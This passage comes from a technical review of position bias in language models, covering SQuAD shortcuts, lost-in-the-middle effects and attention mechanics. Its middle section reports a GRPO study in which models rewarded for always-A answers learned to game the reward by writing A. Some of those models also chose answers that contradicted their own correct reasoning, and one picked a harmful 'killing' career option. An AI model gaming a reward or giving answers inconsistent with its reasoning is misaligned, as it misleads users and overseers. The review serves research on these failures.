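Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and g(X) is a positive weight the model learns to set for each passage X. For the first-sentence data, log bᵢ is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. Training fits the combined prediction p̂ to the answers, but at test time the researchers use p without the prior.

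The prior already accounts for the answer being in the first sentence, so the model gains little by learning this too. It can improve the combined prediction mainly by identifying which words in that sentence answer the question.

The size of the weight strongly affects how much training lowers a late word's score. Suppose an early word is correct, and a late word has the same score in the model. Without the prior, each has a probability of 50%, and the training step lowers the late word's score in proportion to that probability. With a weight of 1, the prior makes the early word 2.7 times as likely as the late one, so the late word still has a 27% chance and its score falls about half as much as it would without the prior. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which makes the early word about 1,700 times as likely. The late word's probability is then about 0.06%, so training hardly lowers its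 score.

The results match this arithmetic. With the weight fixed at 1, BERT's overall score rose only from 37.48 to 42.24, but with the learned weight it reached 81.64. On answers outside the first sentence, the learned weight raised the score from 12.12 to 79.79. This is close to the result of cutting the passages, probably because a strong prior also rules out later words as answers, even though the model still reads them.

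The method helped the other models too, raising XLNet's score from 45.27 to 79.16 and BiDAF's from 27.92 to 62.84. With the full SQuAD training set, which has answers throughout the passages, it left BERT's score almost unchanged, at 88.44 compared with 88.63.

PriDe divides a similar prior out of a trained model's multiple-choice answers, while this method keeps the model from learning the prior. Preventing it can help when the preference would otherwise stop the model from learning to use part of the text.

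### Next to a shared word

A shortcut can also depend on the answer's position relative to other words in the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, measured an answer's position from the nearest word that the passage shares with the question. For example, the question "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?" is paired with a passage in which the magazine "is released twice a year". The nearest shared word, "is", comes two words before the answer, "twice", so the relative position is −2.

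If the answer runs from word s to word e, a shared word at position j has distance j − s if it comes before the answer, 0 if it is inside the answer, and j − e if it comes after. The relative position d is the distance closest to zero among the shared words.

The team filtered SQuAD into four training sets of 21,266 to 33,256 questions and trained a BERT model on each. The table shows the models' F1 scores on test questions grouped by d. Relative positions that occurred in training are in bold.

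| Training questions | d ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | **82.2** | **90.8** | **90.3** | **86.5** | **92.5** | **90.1** | **81.4** |
| Shared word before the answer | **78.2** | **88.3** | **88.4** | 67.8 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| Shared word right next to it | 65.6 | 77.7 | **88.7** | 70.0 | **90.9** | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Shared word inside it | 60.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 | **82.9** | 67.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 |
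| Shared word after it | 68.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 63.2 | **90.3** | **89.4** | **75.4** |

A model trained only on answers to the right of a shared word did well on other answers in that position, but scored about 21 points below the fully trained model when the answer came just before the shared word. The smaller training sets aren't the main reason, because scores for familiar relative positions stayed fairly close to the fully trained model's. Filtering may also have removed certain kinds of question, which could explain part of the loss.

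This shortcut is much weaker than the preference for the first sentence. It is also harder to detect by moving text around, because the shared word is usually near the answer and moves with it, so shuffling the sentences would leave most of these distances unchanged. To use the shortcut, a model has to compare the question with the passage, which makes it more like an agent using a landmark than one heading for a fixed corner.

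The repair uses the same formula as before, but Shinoda and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with a second BERT model. Its only input is which passage words also appear in the question, so it can learn any shortcut based on distance from those words, and the researchers don't have to know the direction in advance. For the model trained on answers to the right of a shared word, the repair raised the score at d = 1 from 71.6 to 82.7 and lowered it at d = −1 from 88.4 to 86.3.

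### Which shortcuts models learn first

Real training sets often allow several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa compared three in extractive question answering:

- choosing an answer from the first sentence
- choosing from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
- choosing the only name, date or other entity of the type that the question asks for

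They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, only on questions that all three rules could solve, then tested them on questions that only one rule could solve. On both SQuAD and the Google search questions, both models scored highest when the first-sentence rule worked, and this score rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps. But the models also scored higher when either of the other rules worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

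The team also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn. They trained a model on a small part of the data, had it predict the next part, added that part to the training data and repeated the process. The total

L = −Σ log₂ P(correct answer | question, earlier training data)

is lower when the model learns the task from fewer examples. On the Google search questions, BERT's total was 6.28 thousand bits when only position worked, 12.24 when only word matching worked and 11.76 when only the entity type worked. On SQuAD the differences were smaller, and RoBERTa found word matching easier than position (3.73 against 4.22).

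To find out how many counterexamples are needed, they trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share with answers outside the first sentence. When that share was about 70%, the model did equally well on both kinds of question. With a higher share, its score on first-sentence answers fell. For the word-matching and entity-type shortcuts, at almost every share of counterexamples, BERT scored higher on questions where the shortcut worked, so changing the mix wasn't enough. The position shortcut, which BERT learned most readily, was the easiest to correct by changing the mix.

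The 70% figure is the share of counterexamples at which the model does equally well on questions with answers in the first sentence and on the rest. A model may stop relying mainly on position with fewer counterexamples. Equal performance is a much stricter test than the one for CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's behavior. Ordinary SQuAD is already close to the 70% balance, since Ko and colleagues found that about 68% of its training answers are outside the first sentence. That fits BERT's nearly identical scores after ordinary training, 88.68 for first-sentence answers and 88.61 for the rest.

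Other datasets are skewed unintentionally. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) traces a position bias in search models to MS MARCO, a large collection of questions and passages in which answers tend to come early. The people who built it had to judge ten passages for each question, which may have led them to favor those with an early answer.

### From marking words to writing them

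These older models are easy to bias because their output is a position in the text. A model that generates text instead chooses from a vocabulary, in which no entry stands for a position such as the first sentence. Ko and colleagues expected text-generating models to be less biased for this reason, but they didn't test any.

The argument about training steps does apply to answer letters. If a model learns from multiple-choice questions whose answer is always A, every step raises the score of the token "A" and lowers those of "B", "C" and "D", whatever the options are. The simplest result would be an action proxy, unlike BERT's first-sentence shortcut.

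A text generator could still learn a similar shortcut if its internal layers came to rely more on early sentences. Training BERT on skewed data changed its internal processing as well as its output. Its answers depended more on the word information kept in its last few layers, and that information was concentrated at the front of the passage. But BERT processes text in both directions, while most text generators process it from left to right, so the effect may differ in size.

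There is little direct evidence from supervised training of text generators. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that Llama models still favored some options after training on multiple-choice questions. This shows that ordinary training doesn't remove the bias, but leaves open what a deliberately skewed training set would do. Balasubramanian and colleagues list training on skewed data among the experiments they did not run.

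The repairs should be easier to apply to multiple-choice questions than to passages. Shuffling sentences can destroy a text's meaning, but most lists of options mean the same in any order, so developers can easily shuffle them during training. The exceptions are options that refer to one another, such as "both A and B". Developers could also train with a fixed prior over the letters, using the formula that worked for BERT. Neither repair would remove a preference for early passages in a long document, because the passages aren't in the shuffled list.

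## Reinforcement learning in which option A is always correct

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning only scores what a model writes, so it rewards any method that gets a high score. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar built probably the closest language-model version of CoinRun. Their models were rewarded for answering arithmetic questions correctly, and the correct answer was always option A.

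### One reward, two ways to earn it

The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options for each question, modeled on common mistakes, and 1,266 training questions remained after filtering. Mishra and colleagues made two versions of this set, one with the right answer always at A and one with its letter chosen at random. The wording, the options and the reward are the same in both, and neither contains a wrong label.

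They trained ten models on each version, with up to three random seeds. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. In the first of three training stages, a model wrote only a letter. In the second, it wrote a letter followed by its reasoning, and in the third, it wrote its reasoning first. At every stage, it earned one reward for the right format and another for the right letter, but none for good reasoning or for choosing a letter that matched its reasoning. They tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

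The training algorithm was group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt i gets an advantage

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where rᵢ is its reward. Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. If attempts are simply right or wrong, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, only the numbers of each matter. With n₊ right attempts and n₋ wrong ones, every right attempt has an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) and every wrong one −√(n₊/n₋).

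If A is correct and six of eight attempts end in A, each of the six gets +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. Each of the six gets the same value whether it came from correct arithmetic or from a habit of writing A.

A model that solves 67% of the questions gets 67% of the correctness reward by solving them and 100% by writing A, so training favors the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues say that solving the problem and choosing A earn identical rewards, but that is true only for a model that never makes mistakes. Once every attempt ends in A, all the attempts at a question get the same score. GRPO learns nothing from such questions, which *The Halt Vector* (2026) calls "dead", so it can't correct the shortcut.

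### Which models learned the shortcut

Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the shuffled test fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after shuffled training. After always-A training, it scored 26% and answered A on 99% of the questions. The larger Qwen models mostly kept a high accuracy and a low share of A answers.

The Llama figures suggest that the model could still do the arithmetic. If A is correct on about a quarter of the test questions, a model that writes A 94% of the time can answer at most 25% + 6% = 31% of them correctly. Llama reached that maximum, so it was apparently almost always right when it chose another letter.

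Strong models may resist the shortcut because GRPO learns by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question, and nearly all of their attempts are right. If each attempt has a 67% chance of being right, 96% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong attempts. With an 82% chance, 80% of groups do, and with a 98% chance, only 15% do. A model that already solves nearly everything therefore gets few updates that favor A. Mishra and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and size is clearly not the only factor, since Llama 3.1-8B learned the shortcut and the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B mostly didn't.

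A related experiment seems to show the opposite, that a shortcut forms only where the model learns its task well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) used GRPO to train a model that could search the web or run Python code. They put an irrelevant tag, such as "[WEB_INDEX_742]", in front of every factual question. When they later put the tag in front of school math problems, where searching is useless, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Similar tags on the math questions in training didn't produce a comparable habit of running Python, and the model had made little progress on those questions.

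The two results are compatible. Searching earned a reward only after the model had learned to search well, and the tag could then become associated with searching. Writing A earns a reward without any skill, so even a weak model can learn to do it.

### Right sums, wrong letters

In one test question, juice box A costs 4 dollars, B costs 5 dollars more than A, and C costs 7 dollars more than A. The model must say how much more C costs than B. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly works out that B costs 9 dollars, C costs 11 dollars and the difference is 2, which is option D, but it then answers option A, which is 3.

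Mishra and colleagues describe this reasoning as explicitly rejecting A, but the reasoning never mentions the options. The model calculates the right number, then fails to find the letter beside it. The example is also slightly confusing because one of the juice boxes is called A.

They measured such splits between reasoning and answer in two ways. The first is a numeric check, which counts a split if the last number in the reasoning is correct but the answer letter is wrong. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. The table gives both as percentages of the test questions, averaged over seeds.

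| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5 | 4.9 | 21.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
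| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.2 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7 | 9.9 | 31.1 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The judge finds more splits than the numeric check partly because the check is strict. The check would miss reasoning that gets the right value and then mentions another number, or that sets the problem up correctly and stops early. The judge probably also counts some splits that aren't there, since it finds them on 31.1% of the questions for Gemma 3 1B after shuffled training, which did not favor A.

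The increase from shuffled to always-A training is therefore more informative than the rate. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase is 19 points by the numeric check and 60 points by the judge. A model that always writes A gets only about 75% of the questions wrong, so if the judge's figure is accurate, most of this model's errors followed sound reasoning. The smallest models show no clear increase, probably because they rarely reach the right number. Qwen2.5-14B shows little increase because it kept choosing the right letters.

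The comparison with shuffled training matters because a model can choose a letter that contradicts its own reasoning even without a skewed answer key. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly finds that the largest factor of 54,321, other than 54,321 itself, is 18,107, but then chooses B when 18,107 is option C. They suggest that GRPO had rewarded the model for letters it guessed correctly by luck. But they trained the model on math problems that almost never list options, so it may just be bad at matching answers to letters.

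*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) measured how often a model's answers about images and videos agreed with its reasoning. Ordinary GRPO lowered agreement from 85.2% to 81.3% on visual math problems and from 82.3% to 79.7% on a video benchmark. These drops are small compared with the effect of always-A training on Qwen2.5-3B.

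In another test, Huang and colleagues kept the model's reasoning, shuffled the options and asked for the answer again. GRPO raised the share of unchanged answers on the video benchmark from 31.4% to 49.8%. The figures are low partly because the reasoning often ends by naming a letter, which is usually wrong after the shuffle. An extra reward for getting both answers right raised the share to 74.6%. A model that always writes A could earn that reward only when the right answer was at A both times.

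*Mat-Pref* (2026) likewise reports that GRPO made answers to materials science questions more consistent when the options were reordered. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't create position shortcuts by itself, and the skewed answer key likely caused them in the always-A models.

Even in the models that can still do the arithmetic, this skill does nothing for the shortcut, unlike the CoinRun agent's jumping and dodging.

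### New questions and a second round of training

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the shortcut carries over to other subjects, using 50 MMLU questions, ten from each of five subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote A on 24% to 32% of them after shuffled training and on 72% to 80% after always-A training. One run of Qwen2.5-3B wrote A on 34% after shuffled training and 82% after always-A training. Chance is very unlikely to produce such large differences, even with 50 questions. However, these are the strongest cases, and the effect was not universal.

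In another test, the models had to help choose a career between earning money by killing people (option A) and earning it through honest work (option B). After always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% for both the original model and the one with shuffled training. When the options were swapped, the always-A model never chose killing. The training had therefore taught it to prefer the letter A or the first slot, not the harmful content.

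This is still a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose killing. In the example Mishra and colleagues print, the model gives its choice before its reasoning, as in the second training stage, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning first would have changed the choice.

To test whether the habit was reversible, they trained the always-A models for another 200 steps on the shuffled questions. Qwen2.5-3B's judge-measured rate of splits fell from 65.9% to 0.7%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate fell only to 25.4%, and two of its runs still wrote A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose killing in 70% of samples. Two runs of Llama 3.2-3B wrote A on 76% and 72% of the MMLU questions. A developer who checked only math accuracy could miss some of these lasting effects.

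GRPO may be poorly suited to removing a habit this strong. If a model writes A 99% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts at a question end in A, and the correctness reward then provides no signal. If it writes A 94% of the time, the chance is still 61%. But this can't be the only reason that training effects persist, because the maze agents that Brown and Young trained with a different algorithm also kept their earlier preferences.

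### A letter or a place

Mishra and colleagues say their models learned an answer-position policy. But A was also the first option in every question, so the results fit a habit of writing A and a preference for the first slot equally well. The career question doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because the option that moved from A to B also moved from first to second.

The training procedure makes the letter habit more likely. In the first stage, the letter was the model's whole answer, so the correctness reward applied directly to the choice of letter. GRPO can also produce a fixed answer when there is no list of options. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model was rewarded for matching the majority of its own attempts at math problems, and it ended up answering "1" almost every time. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%,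 about the share of problems whose answer was 1.

The early stages also make the splits between reasoning and answer harder to interpret. The models could learn to write A before they had to reason before answering, and nothing later rewarded them for using their reasoning. Training that started with the third stage might produce a different rate of splits. But the stages can't be the whole cause, because the models with shuffled training went through them too.

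Another open question is whether the always-A models settle on their answer before they start reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on math problems whose index number was the answer, then measured how committed the models were to an answer after each step of their reasoning. The models tended to become confident early when they relied on the index number, and more gradually when they actually solved the problem. The same measurement could show whether the always-A models choose A from the start or switch to it at the end.

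An experimenter could separate the effect of the letter from that of the slot without any new training. They could test the existing models on questions with both the letters and the contents scrambled, as in the last version of the question about corn, so that each possible rule selects a different option. They could then estimate how much each rule contributes by using many questions arranged in different ways.

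New training runs could then make either the letter or the position predict the right answer, but not both. In one version, the right answer would always have the letter A but appear in a random slot. In the other, it would always come first but have a random letter. To master the second version, a model would have to solve the problem or find the letter of the first option, since writing the same letter every time wouldn't work. A model that learned to find that letter would have something much closer to a location proxy.

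Repeating the experiment with a different letter would also be useful. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, so a letter the model often writes should be easier to learn than one it rarely writes.

### Skewed answer keys in practice

Real datasets are unlikely to have every right answer at A, but language models often place the right answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai had ten models write questions about school subjects and news articles. Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of them put few right answers at D.

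Without the letters, DeepSeek-Reasoner put the right answer first in 55.2% of its questions, up from 28.5%, the largest increase of any model tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead put it third in 48.5% of its questions.

Asking a model to distribute the right answers evenly doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) gave six models this instruction, and all six still strongly favored some positions. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of its right answers at C and only 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. GPT-4o also put about 80% of its right answers at B or C in *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025). The instruction worked better for Tang and colleagues, especially with reasoning models, perhaps because each model wrote many questions in one response and could keep count.

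Such skews also appear in finished datasets. In *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a set of 3,190 model-written questions about Vietnamese traditional medicine, the right answer was originally B for 50.3% of questions and D for 7.2%. The developers shuffled the options before testing any models.

Training on the unshuffled version would reward a different strategy from always-A training. Always writing B would be right only 50.3% of the time, so a capable model would do better by answering the questions. It would do best by using the content and favoring B when unsure. B is correct seven times as often as D, so a model that is 80% sure of D and 10% sure of B from the content alone should only just prefer D. An uneven answer key therefore rewards a strong preference for the more common position when the model is unsure. Most position effects in current models look like this, though nobody has traced them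 to such a dataset.

It is also unclear how unevenly the right answers must be spread across the options before a model learns to ignore the content. Mishra and colleagues tested only the extreme case, in which A was the right answer to every training question. There is no figure for GRPO on multiple-choice questions comparable to the 2% of moved-coin levels in CoinRun.

Training can also skew a model's choices without an uneven answer key. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on questions with only two options, so the right answer was always A or B. They then tested the models on ten-option questions with the right answers spread evenly from A to J. Both models chose A and B too often, whereas models trained on ten options chose the letters almost evenly. The models trained on two options were also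 less accurate on this test (52.4% against 58.6% for Llama). As in the always-A experiment, the favored letters also labeled the first options in the list.

Laya's training program keeps the answer options in their listed order unless the user turns shuffling on, and its documentation warns that a model trained without shuffling can learn a position preference. When Khan and L retrained Laya in its usual layout without shuffling, reordering the options changed 11.4% of its answers, compared with 7.2% after training with shuffling.

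According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded multiple-choice questions from reinforcement learning or rewrote them without options. The teams' main concern was that models could earn rewards by guessing, but removing the options also keeps models from learning to favor a particular letter or position during this training.

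## Facts placed early, midway or late in a long context

Position can still affect a model's answer when a question has no multiple-choice options, because the fact that answers it has to be somewhere in the prompt. Search assistants, for example, often give a model many retrieved documents, and only one may contain the answer. The model replies in words, so a habit of choosing a particular letter can't affect the result, but the position of that document in the context can.

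### The lost middle of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used 2,655 Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. They placed that passage at different positions among 9, 19 or 29 others that a search system ranked as highly relevant but that lacked the answer.

Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. Moving that passage could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. The model scored 88.3% when given only that passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model scored lower than it did with no passages.

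Liu and colleagues found the same trend when they shuffled the other passages and said in the prompt that the order was random. This tested one possible reason for the trend, that a model could have learned to expect search results in their usual order of relevance.

"Lost in the Middle" also tested whether models could look up a random key in a list of up to 300 key-value pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), a version that accepts longer prompts, found only 45.6% of the values in its worst case, but found all of them when the requested key also appeared before the list. The early copy helps because a model that processes text from left to right otherwise can't tell which pair matters until it reaches the request. Repeating the question made little difference when models answered questions from Wikipedia passages, so seeing the request too late can't fully explain their errors there.

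MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before instruction training, which could have favored the beginning of the prompt because instructions often come first. After that training, the gap between its best and worst positions was about 4 points, down from nearly 10. The smallest Llama-2 model favored only the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones had the U-shaped curve.

### Twenty documents in 2026

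Accuracy varies much less with position in current models. Li and colleagues repeated the test on the eight models from their multiple-choice experiments, using 500 questions in each of four languages. Each question came with 20 documents, with the relevant one placed first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

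| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The English gaps average 3.1 points. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points amounts to about ten questions, which could be noise. If 5% to 10% of its answers changed at random between any two positions, chance would typically produce a gap of 1.6 to 2.3 points. Still, most of the models did better at both ends than in the middle, and noise wouldn't keep producing that pattern. The option-order gaps in the same models follow a different pattern, with the first option generally having the advantage.

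The drop from more than 20 points to about 3 probably overstates the progress. Liu and colleagues surrounded the right passage with the most relevant wrong ones they could find, whereas Li and colleagues drew the other documents at random from the same dataset, which makes them easier to tell apart from the right one.

The middle of a long input isn't always the worst place for a fact. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the fact placed at one of six depths. The models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than when it was at the start.

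When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length, their accuracy varied less with the position of the facts. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 handled better with its thinking mode on. They attribute the ordinary mode's errors to a failure to compare conflicting documents in 38% of these cases, and to a failure to pick out the most relevant document in 28%. Even a test with one right document can therefore require a model to choose between claims.

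### Overlooking a fact or siding with a claim

When a model misses a fact in the middle of a prompt, it fails to use a passage that would have led it to the right answer. It is not pursuing a competing target at either end of the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores below 56.1% are therefore closer to a lost skill than to a wrong goal.

A model can show a position preference only when it can use two claims that lead to different answers. If it picks the earlier claim in both orders of a swap test, position has influenced its choice. This is closer to what the maze agent did when it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

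When two documents contradict each other, a model may give the answer from the first only because it failed to use the second. To rule out this access problem, an experimenter also has to show that the second document affects the answer.

### Two documents that disagree

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had two web documents, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. The models answered with both documents in each order, with each document alone, and with neither.

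Every model was more accurate when the correct document came first, by 11.1 points on average, and reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers. If f is the share of a model's answers that changed and d is its difference in accuracy, the model followed the first document in both orders (f + d)/2 of the time and the second document in both orders (f − d)/2 of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

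| Model | Accuracy, correct document first | Accuracy, incorrect document first | Followed the first document twice | Followed the second document twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 61.5 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5 | 71.3 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Phi-4 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6 | 72.9 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1 | 75.9 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6 | 81.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

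Qwen3-8B's reversals almost all favor the first document. Qwen3.5-9B is nearly neutral overall, and its 2.1-point difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant. However, document order still changed about one in nine of its answers.

The models gave the second document less weight than the first, but they did use it. Their average accuracy was 42.5% with only the incorrect document. Adding the correct document raised accuracy by 40 points to 82.5% when it came first, and by 29 points to 71.4% when it came second. The models may have extracted less information from the second document, which a further test could check by putting an irrelevant document in front of it.

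Position can also decide answers that a model gives with great confidence. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B was almost certain of "yes" with the supporting document first (log-odds of "yes" 9.44) and almost certain of "no" with it second (−14.00). If we write these log-odds as c + κ and c − κ, where c reflects the content and κ the order, then c = −2.28 and κ = 11.72. The content was fairly balanced, so order decided a fairly close case, but a κ this large could also outweigh a considerable difference in content.

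The prompt in this experiment put the question before the documents, so the first document was also the one nearest the question. The model may be responding to a document's place in the order or to its distance from the question. Zarei and colleagues found that most judges favored the summary next to the article, and nearness could have a similar effect here. Moving the question below the documents would help distinguish the two explanations.

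### Other conflicts, other directions

Other experiments differ on whether earlier or later evidence has the advantage. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models gave up an answer less often when the documents confirming it came first. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to resolve conflicts between written and numerical evidence in favor of the more recently dated source, and they generally did better when that source came later in the prompt. The models may treat text as chronological, but later evidence also had an advantage in baseline tests without the date cue.

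Content can outweigh position when a model chooses between conflicting facts. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) showed models two tables with conflicting values, in both orders. When the tables named no source, many models strongly favored one position. However, the models answered "A" for the first table and "B" for the second, so they may have been favoring a letter. When the tables named their sources, Llama-3.1-70B's preference for certain sources overcame its strong position bias.

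*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for early evidence in summaries. The researchers asked seven models to summarize several pieces of evidence. They then estimated each piece's contribution by measuring how much adding it to a separate small model's prompt raised the probability that model gave the summary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first piece contributed 69.0% when the documents described different things with the same name (an equal share would be roughly 34%), 38.4% when they differed in level of detail (roughly 19%) and 35.0% when they took opposing views (roughly 22%). Randomly reordering the evidence didn't remove the advantage.

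The 69.0% isn't really evidence of siding with a claim, because documents about two people with the same name don't contradict each other. A summary that covers only the first has left something out. The small model that measures the contributions may have its own position bias. When Yang and colleagues tried other measuring models, the size of the imbalance changed, but the ranking of the tested models hardly did.

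They then moved Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors towards the average of the vectors it produced for each piece of evidence alone. Accuracy on questions with conflicting dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. But this also makes the model's state more like its state for a shorter prompt with no conflict, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to order.

Yang and colleagues call the advantage of early evidence an inherent architectural preference. They tested only trained models, so their experiments don't establish this. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* also reports an advantage for later evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for the beginning. The architecture could still contribute a positional bias that training and the task strengthen or reverse.

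### Four tokens and a mask

A transformer represents each token as a vector, and each of its layers updates that vector with information from other tokens. The attention mechanism gives every visible token a weight that sets how much it contributes, and the weights add up to 1. In most text generators, a causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it, which prevents the model from using the words it is learning to predict.

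Suppose a text has four tokens, and each one attends equally to itself and every token before it. Token 1 attends only to itself. Token 2 gives 1/2 of its weight to each of the first two tokens, token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and token 4 gives 1/4 to each of the four. After one layer, the last token has therefore drawn equally from every position.

In the second layer, token 4 again averages the four vectors, but each of these is now a mixture. Its total weights on the original tokens are

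- token 1: 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 25/48
- token 2: 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 13/48
- token 3: 1/4 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 7/48
- token 4: 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/48.

More than half the weight is now on token 1, although no layer gives it extra weight. This is because every later token's vector already contains some of token 1. Token 4 has the least weight because only its own vector contains any of it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this concentration continues in deeper networks even when the weights depend on the text. In their theorem, token j's share of the last token's mixture after t layers is at most about

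C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t for every j > 1,

where C and ε are positive constants. Each of these shares shrinks exponentially with depth, so the first token eventually takes everything. Limiting each token to a short window of earlier ones slows this down but doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes that the matrices that produce the attention weights stay bounded, as do the accumulated products of the matrices that transform the content. It also leaves out a major part of real transformers, the residual connections.

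### The path that skips attention

A residual connection adds a layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If attention contributes a share α and the old vector keeps the rest, one layer is

N = (1 − α)I + αM,

where M contains the attention weights and I leaves every token unchanged. With α = 1/2, two layers give N² = I/4 + M/2 + M²/4. Token 4 now gets 1/4 from the path that skips both layers, 1/8 from paths that use attention once, and 1/64 from the path that uses it twice. The last token's weights on tokens 1 to 4 become 49/192, 37/192, 31/192 and 75/192, or about 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. This is a U-shape, even though the network hasn't learned anything and doesn't prefer either end.

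Positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position, also affects how much attention tokens get. One method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by a fixed amount for every token of distance, so nearby tokens get more weight. RoPE, which is more common in current models, rotates the vectors used to calculate the scores by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE has a similar but weaker effect if the model relies on the slowest rotations.

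A preference for nearby tokens in each layer doesn't guarantee one in the whole network. Without residual connections, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

(number of routes through the layers) × e^(−mx).

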